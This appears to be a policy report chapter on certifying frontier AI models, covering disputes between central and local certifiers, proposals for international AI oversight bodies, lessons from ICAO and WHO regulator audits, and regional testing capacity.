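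A central body can review individual decisions by national authorities. In the data protection case against Meta that ended in 2023, the Irish authority proposed to stop the company from sending European users' data to the United States, but without a fine. Other national authorities objected. The European Data Protection Board, on which all of them sit, sided with the objectors, and the Irish authority had to fine Meta €1.2 billion. The board corrected what it saw as leniency without removing the Irish authority from the case. However, the dispute lasted for years, and developers could release several generations of frontier models in that time.

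A central authority can act faster by taking over a case from a local body. When the European Commission opens a competition case, national competition authorities lose the power to pursue it themselves. Taking over works well when a case affects several countries or a local body is neglecting it. It is also the easiest power to abuse, because a central authority that expects a refusal to certify, and dislikes it, can take the case the day before the decision. The law should therefore list the permitted grounds for taking over a case and require the central authority to publish the local body's draft findings with its own decision.

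Withdrawing recognition is a credible threat only if the local body's authority came from the centre. The Commission can withdraw recognition from a notified body immediately because that body acts on its behalf. It cannot do this to a member state such as Germany, whose authority has its powers under the Act and national law, so its remedy there is the slow infringement procedure. The central authority also needs enough staff to take over the work. With 36 evaluators, the AI Office could replace one failing assessor more easily than it could absorb a large country's caseload.

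Under a sensible scheme, the central authority would require reports and audits from every local body, review only contested decisions, and have the right to take over a case only in an emergency or after a long delay. Local bodies should also receive the central authority's test results and be allowed to publish objections, so that they can expose it if it treats an important company too leniently.

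### When a local body refuses

Suppose Congress has created a federal certifier and New York has given its office the power to certify models. Both certify a model only if it gives usable help with a biological weapon in no more than 5 of 100 attempts. New York's testers count 8 and refuse the certificate, while federal testers count 4 and want to grant it.

The two results may not conflict. With only 100 attempts each, chance could easily produce 8 in one test and 4 in the other. Combined, they give 12 in 200, or 6 per cent, and the true rate could plausibly lie between about 3.5 and 10 per cent. The testers would need roughly 2,000 attempts to tell a true rate of 6 per cent from the limit of 5 per cent. They should run these jointly before either side accuses the other of bad judgment.

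If a New York team and a federal team get different results for the same model, they should compare their methods before combining the results. If New York's team scored higher because it had found a better way past the safeguards, averaging the results would be a mistake. A real attacker would use the better method, so the federal team should adopt it and test again. Finding better methods this way is the main benefit of having a second body test a model, and the country would lose it if the central authority could simply overrule the first refusal.

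Suppose instead that both teams agree on 4 in 100, but New York's legislature has set the limit at 2. More testing cannot settle this because the two governments accept different amounts of risk, so the outcome depends on the law.

| Arrangement | Effect of the local refusal |
|---|---|
| Full pre-emption | None in law |
| ARI's floor | It stands within the state, if state law requires the certificate |
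| EU rules on a developer's own products | The national authority can only ask the AI Office to act |
| China | The application stops before it reaches Beijing |

Under ARI's floor, the developer could keep the model out of New York, add safeguards until it met the lower limit, or challenge the state law in court. A developer that left New York would lose the state's banks and law firms as customers, so most would probably add the safeguards for all users. People in other states would then get a safer model that might also refuse more of their legitimate questions, under a rule they had no vote on. This is a fair objection to the floor, and Congress could address it by allowing stricter state rules only for a few grave dangers.

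Whether the federal certificate can take effect during the dispute also depends on how the developer releases the model. If the developer runs the model on its own servers, it can block most customers in New York, and the certificate can take effect elsewhere. If it plans to publish the weights, a refusal limited to New York is useless, because anyone in the state could download a copy from outside. The federal certificate for such a model should wait until the joint test is finished, with a deadline of perhaps 30 days. The four months that the AI Office has to answer a national authority would be too long.

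If the federal certifier still wants to certify the model after the joint test, it should have to sign a written decision that answers New York's findings point by point, and both sets of results should be public. New York could then bar its own agencies from buying the model, since a state can normally choose its suppliers even where it cannot regulate them.

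## National bodies under international review, and shared capacity

A buyer in Chile who relies on a British or American certificate has to trust an office that nobody in Chile has examined. Chile could send its own experts to London and Washington, but if 50 importing countries did the same, the certifiers would spend much of their time hosting inspections. An international organisation could instead examine each national body once and publish the result. Aviation and medicines already have reviews of this kind, and at least two proposals would introduce them for AI.

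### Certifying countries instead of companies

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify countries and leave national regulators to certify models and companies. It would check that each country had written the agreed minimum standards into law and could enforce them. To judge enforcement, it would probably look at results as well as statutes. The Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, already grades countries on 11 practical outcomes.

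Suppose a Korean developer wants to train a large model and sell it in France. It tells the Korean regulator beforehand how it will train the model and on which computers. The regulator examines the risks, checks that the training ran on the declared machines and sets conditions for release. International auditors examine the Korean regulator's work, and French law allows the model to be sold because Korea holds a certificate. If Korea lost the certificate, France would have to bar Korean AI and any goods whose supply chains included it. Countries that make advanced chips could also stop selling them to Korea.

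Under one possible standard sketched in the proposal, a country would have to license models trained with more than about 10^24 operations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 AI chips. The model threshold is one hundredth of the one in New York's law. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed developers and report customers who were training frontier models. None of the three bodies followed here could meet this standard in late 2026, because none operates under a licensing law, although China's filing system comes closest.

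A country would still choose how to organise its regulator, how to make developers liable for harm and whether to go beyond the minimum. Its developers' secrets would stay in the country, because foreign auditors would examine the regulator and not the developers. Military AI would stay outside the scheme.

Trager and colleagues suggest that countries should have to write the trade restrictions into their own law before they can get a certificate. Punishment for breaking the agreement would then be automatic, so governments would need political will to prevent it rather than to impose it, as they normally do.

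#### A leading country stays out

The penalty would work much better against Korea than against the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails. If the United States refused review, certified countries would have to ban the American models their companies use every day, and most would probably suspend the rule instead. Trager and colleagues concede that the departure of a few key markets could lead others to leave, weakening or ending the agreement.

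Rival organisations could also end up certifying countries. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). Its stated purposes include safe AI development, but it does not certify countries. If it started to, and a group of American allies did the same, an importer might learn little more from a certificate than which group the exporting country belonged to.

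#### Secrets and borders

Keeping company secrets within a country makes it harder to write good standards. Suppose a developer finds a way to train equally capable models with a tenth of the computing power. Its government knows that the licensing threshold should fall from 10^24 to 10^23 operations, but it cannot explain why without helping foreign competitors. Trager and colleagues suggest copying the International Atomic Energy Agency, which lets governments share intelligence with its director and a few trusted staff. A government could also recommend a standard without giving its technical reasons, but rivals would suspect it was protecting its own companies.

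The restrictions on goods would be hard to enforce. Officials can stop an airliner because it has to land at an airport, but a customs officer inspecting a crate of water pumps cannot tell whether an engineer designed them with a model from an uncertified country, especially if anyone can download that model.

Experience with money laundering suggests that outside pressure changes laws. In 2022, 76 per cent of countries complied with the task force's recommendations, compared with 36 per cent in 2012. This increase is weaker evidence that the rules reduced crime. The proposal also cites the fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, despite far more passengers, but better aircraft must account for much of that fall.

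### An agency that inspects data centres

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency that would set safety standards, help more countries benefit from AI, and monitor individual developers and data centres. The agency would start by comparing what developers publish with what they promised and with what the national institutes found. Later, it could send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip failed to respond in time, it might be in use for an undeclared training run.

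Visits to data centres would come last, and inspectors might check only a few randomly chosen racks for tampering. Setting up such inspections could take a long time. The International Atomic Energy Agency took 13 years after its founding to agree on its inspection model.

Countries that failed the agency's review would lose access to advanced AI chips. Only about one chip in 400,000 is this advanced, and the companies that make these chips, or the machines that produce them, are concentrated in the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea. The chips also go out of date quickly, so a country could not rely on a stockpile for long. Officials can count and track chip shipments, which makes this penalty easier to enforce than a ban on goods made with the help of AI.

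| | International AI Organization (Trager and colleagues) | International AI Agency (Belfield) |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the review | A country's laws and its regulator | National rules, developers and data centres |
| Access to company secrets | Little, unless a country asks for help | More, though inspections would try to limit it |
| Main penalty | Loss of markets for AI products | Loss of advanced chips |
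| Likely members | As many countries as will join | American allies, probably without China |

Belfield sees the two designs as points on a spectrum. For small countries they are nearly the same, because Trager's organisation would also monitor companies for governments that asked it to. Belfield's plan has the same difficulty if a leading country refuses review. The United States designs the most important chips, so the other members could hardly withhold them from it.

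The plan also depends on American trade policy. Belfield expected the restrictions on chip sales to China to last, but in December 2025 Trump announced that he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chips there. A government that trades access to chips for other concessions cannot credibly reserve them for countries with good AI regulators. Belfield notes that the plan would make less sense if better algorithms, or training spread across many sites, reduced the need for huge data centres.

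### How aviation and medicines judge a regulator

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency with 193 member states, audits how well governments supervise aviation. Its auditors use standard questions, each belonging to one of eight "critical elements". These are aviation law, detailed regulations, the organisation of the authority, qualified staff, technical guidance and tools, certification, continuing surveillance and the resolution of safety issues. A country's score rises with each question it satisfies, and each one it fails produces a formal finding.

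Scores in the 2022 to 2024 audits averaged 68.67 per cent, according to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach*. The weakest elements were the resolution of safety issues at 57.14 per cent, surveillance at 63.07 per cent and qualified staff at 63.21 per cent. Asian Aviation reports that the same three were weakest in 2025, so governments evidently find it harder to employ people to enforce aviation laws than to pass them.

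An average can hide that problem. If all eight elements counted equally, a country that scored 100 per cent on the first three and 50 per cent on the other five would average 68.75 per cent, almost exactly the world average. That country would meet only half of the practical requirements, even with excellent laws.

Other governments act on weak results. If the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) finds that a country falls short of ICAO's standards, it can bar that country's airlines from the United States. In 2015 ICAO flagged a significant safety concern in Thailand. Japan and South Korea then refused new flights by Thai airlines, and the FAA lowered Thailand's rating. ICAO lifted its warning in 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until 2025.

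Countries can also improve quickly. Logistafrica's *Nigeria* reports that the country's score rose from 70.12 per cent in 2023 to 91.45 in April 2026, after the authorities corrected many of the faults ICAO had found. Small countries can do well too. Fiji scored 76.25 per cent, against an Asia-Pacific average of 66.6, according to FBC News' *Fiji tops global aviation safety* (2026). ICAO can organise help. After an audit of Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States went there to train its staff.

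However, the reviews are slow. ICAO's *USOAP Insight* (2026) reports only 20 audit activities in 2025, plus seven postponements. ICAO recorded 2,862 new findings that year and closed 985. An AI regulator reviewed at that pace might examine several generations of models between visits.

#### The four levels for medicines regulators

The World Health Organization (WHO) gives medicines regulators a level instead of a percentage.

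| Level | State of the regulator |
|---|---|
| 1 | Some parts of a regulatory system exist |
| 2 | The system is developing and performs some essential functions |
| 3 | The system is stable, works well and fits together |
| 4 | The system performs at an advanced level and keeps improving |

WHO examines functions such as clinical trials, inspections and laboratory testing. A regulator's overall level is the level of its weakest function, so good laws cannot make up for a missing laboratory. WHO has estimated that about seven in ten countries are below level 3. In 2018 Tanzania became the first African country to reach level 3, and in 2022 Singapore became the first country to reach level 4.

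Level 3 matters most to countries that make vaccines. A manufacturer generally needs WHO's approval to sell to United Nations agencies, and it can get that approval only if its home regulator has reached level 3 for vaccines. Manufacturers therefore lose business when their government neglects its regulator.

The WHO method suits AI certification better than the aviation audit's does, because a certifier that could test for cyber risks but not biological ones should not pass on its average score. But the aviation audit has the more useful list of elements, because it treats law, people, certificates and enforcement separately.

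### The EU AI Office against the eight elements

An ICAO audit covers a country's whole system, but the same elements can apply to one office. The table covers only the EU AI Office's work on general-purpose models.

| Critical element | EU AI Office, late 2026 | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Primary legislation | Met | The AI Act lets the Commission demand documents and access |
| Specific regulations | Partly met | A code of practice exists, but there is no public standard with pass marks |
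| Organisation and functions | Partly met | The office has defined tasks but no funding settlement of its own, and it also promotes AI |
| Qualified technical staff | Partly met | 36 people worked in the evaluation unit in August |
| Guidance and tools | Partly met | The code guides developers and 60 scientists advise the office, but testing methods are immature |
| Certification | Absent | Developers need no approval before release |
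| Surveillance | Partly met | The first information requests went out in August; evaluations come later and only under set conditions |
| Resolution of safety issues | Partly met | The Commission can fine developers, but cannot yet enforce the rules for older models |

The office meets one element, partly meets six and lacks one. Like the average aviation authority, it is much stronger in law than in practice. It would do worse under WHO's method, because a certifier's overall level could not exceed its level for certification, a function the office doesn't have.

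UK AISI has almost the opposite profile. It would do well on staff and tools, given its large technical team and testing record. An auditor would have to mark legislation, binding regulations and certification as absent. The auditor would mark surveillance and the resolution of safety issues as partly met, because both depend on the developers' consent.

ICAO would ask both bodies some questions that rarely come up in the AI debate. It expects a country to set minimum qualifications for technical staff and keep records of their training. It also recommends using a method to calculate how many staff the authority needs, and paying them well enough to keep them. ICAO expects an authority to supervise any outsiders who do some of its work, which would include private verifiers.

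### Comparing 24 countries

No international body audits AI regulators in this way. The nearest substitute is the comparison of 24 countries that the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based organisation, published in November 2026. Zeng Yi, a Beijing researcher, led the work with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, one of Trager's co-authors.

The researchers answered 130 yes-or-no questions about each country from public documents, with a cut-off of 31 August 2026. They grouped the questions under 22 indicators and gave each country a tier for each indicator, from S at the top to D at the bottom. Each tier required particular arrangements rather than a points total, so many minor policies could not make up for a missing power. The researchers treat S and A as signs of "relatively stable arrangements". They publish no overall scores or ranking of countries.

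| Area | Ratings of S or A | Weakest indicator | Countries with S or A on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Institutions and organisation | 51% | Resources and capacity to implement | 7 of 24 |
| Monitoring and response | 44% | Registers and audits of AI systems | 6 of 24 |
| International cooperation and capacity building | 41% | Cross-border warnings and joint exercises | 7 of 24 |
| Verification and compliance | 36% | Incident reporting | 6 of 24 |
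| Technical safety and evaluation | 34% | Control over deployment | 5 of 24 |
| Accountability | 27% | Data, supply chains and open models | 5 of 24 |

The pattern resembles ICAO's, although the two methods differ too much to compare the percentages. Governments have done more to set up institutions than to test models or control their release. Richer countries were better prepared overall, though the three poorest countries in the sample were about level with the upper-middle-income group but lagged further behind in testing.

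#### What an institute or a budget proves

Under the tier rules, a country with a national safety institute and nothing else earns only a C for coordination and regulation. A dedicated funding line on its own earns a D for resources, the same grade as no funding.

Other indicators are easier to score well on. An institute with dedicated funding earns an A for safety research if it or the government has published one report since 2024, even if the institute has never tested a model. Published attacks on a model's safeguards count towards testing capacity, and the researchers looked for them in companies' own reports as well as public ones. A country could therefore score well because its developers test their own models. On the indicator named after the mutual recognition of certificates, a country can earn an A through joint investigations and rulings against foreign companies, without recognising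 any foreign certificate.

The researchers set out to measure countries' preparedness, but a government deciding whether to trust a foreign certifier needs different evidence. It should ask to see a completed evaluation with its raw results, a case where the certifier made a developer fix a fault, and at least one case where it refused certification. UK AISI could probably supply the evaluation and has examples close to the required fix, but no body could yet show a refusal for a frontier model.

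The survey also relies on public documents, which favours governments that publish more. A missing document counts as a "no", even if the arrangement exists. Under some indicators, a published rule can earn credit before anyone has enforced it.

### Options for countries that cannot build a full body

Most countries will never employ 44 people to test frontier models, and few need to. They have four main options, which they can combine.

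| Option | What the country still needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise another country's certificate | A few experts and the power to suspend recognition | It copies the other certifier's mistakes |
| Join a regional body | An agreement with its neighbours and a share of the cost | Slow decisions |
| Use shared tests | Engineers, computing power and access to the model | Every tester may miss the same danger |
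| Specialise in one kind of test | One strong team | It depends on others for everything else |

#### Recognising a certificate

Recognizing other bodies' test results costs the least, and the practice is well established for electrical products. Under the certification schemes of the International Electrotechnical Commission, testing bodies review one another's work, and member countries are not allowed to repeat tests that another body has done. This saves manufacturers money and prevents countries from using extra tests to keep out foreign products.

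Medicines regulators share evidence as well as decisions. WHO gives national authorities its confidential assessment of a medicine, and they aim to reach their own decision within 90 days. A small AI authority could use British or American test reports in the same way, with perhaps three or four experts able to spot a weak argument. But it would need the full reports, and CAISI's assessments of American models mostly stay inside the US government.

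A country that recognises a certificate should keep the power to suspend it. Authorities around the world had accepted the American certificate for the Boeing 737 MAX. After the second crash, China grounded the aircraft first, then the EU did, and then the United States. China and the EU did not have to repeat the certification to decide that they no longer trusted it.

The World Internet Conference recommends that governments start by exchanging methods and testing models together, and only later explore recognising one another's results. That order makes sense while institutes can still get different scores when they test the same model.

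#### Regional bodies

Aviation authorities in several poor or thinly populated regions share inspectors and expertise through regional safety organisations. These organisations can do technical work for their members, though each country remains responsible under international law. The EU goes further by letting its aviation agency issue certificates valid in every member country.

Since 2024 ICAO has assessed regional organisations under a revised programme. The assessment is voluntary, and the organisations pay for it. Governments can use the resulting score to judge how far to trust an organisation with delegated work. The East African agency completed the first such assessment in October 2024, in two areas. Organisations in Central America, West Africa and the Pacific had already taken part in pilots. The authority for a group of mainly French-speaking African countries was due for assessment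 by the end of 2026.

That assessment came seven years after the first strategy in 2017. ICAO also dropped its plan to grant formal recognition and now issues only a score. This suggests that AI ministers who hope to create a trusted regional certifier in two years may be too optimistic.

The saving could still be large. Ten countries that shared the 44 testers in the earlier example would each pay about $1.5 million a year. The group would also have more influence over developers than any one country would alone, because a company might ignore a request from a single small market. The members would have to decide in advance who settles disagreements, or a developer could delay the whole group by persuading one government to object.

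A country without a regional body could use the service Trager proposes, in which the international organisation would inspect companies on a government's behalf. The government would still have to impose any penalties. The service would save the country the cost of building its own inspectorate and protecting the secrets it collected. It might also reassure foreign buyers, who would have less reason to suspect that officials had been lenient with a local company.

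#### Shared tools and specialists

UK AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running model tests. A government that uses it saves months of programming but still needs people who understand the results. Unlike sharing software, sharing test questions can make the tests less reliable. If every institute uses the same published questions, developers can train their models on them, and all the institutes will miss any danger the questions leave out. Each institute should therefore have some tests of its own that it keeps secret.

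Belfield suggests that institutes could specialise. One might study how models work inside, while another tests whether they help with biological weapons. For smaller countries, testing models in their region's languages is an obvious choice. Testing 24 models a year, with four people spending two weeks on each, would take 192 person-weeks, so a team of five could check how every new frontier model behaves in the region's main languages. Larger institutes could not easily do this work, so they would have a good reason to share their own results in return.

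### What the institutes have learned together

The international network of AI institutes began in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It has no power over its members and does not certify their work.

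Its first joint exercise tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, its tendency to invent facts, and its performance in several languages. Small differences in method changed the results. This matters for recognition because two honest institutes could disagree on whether the same model passes.

In 2025 members tested two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu, with prompts about crime, privacy and other harms. Safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English, and the gap varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers also found they could not rely on an AI model alone to grade the answers, so people who spoke the languages had to check them. A certifier in London or Washington would struggle to check answers in dozens of languages without foreign partners.

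A third exercise, in July 2025, dealt with agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and UK AISI led the work on cyber attacks. Participants focused on how to run such tests, because settings such as the number of attempts can change an agent's score. In February 2026 the network published points of agreement on automated evaluations. Members have begun to agree on methods, which they would need for mutual recognition, but have not agreed on pass marks or promised to accept one another's findings.

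Plans for regional capacity remain at an early stage. In 2025, African researchers proposed a continental AI safety institute and tests in more than 25 African languages. Such an institute could partner with Kenya, which has some experience of joint testing through the network. In Southeast Asia, ASEAN members backed an AI safety network in October 2025, an idea Malaysia had promoted. Latin American and Caribbean governments agreed in Santiago in 2023 to work towards a regional council on AI, but it would coordinate policy rather than test models.

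ASEAN may have the best chance of turning its plan into a testing body. Singapore already leads joint exercises and could train its neighbours' staff, and a market of nearly 700 million people gives developers a reason to cooperate. ASEAN's members would first have to decide whether the network may ask for models before release.
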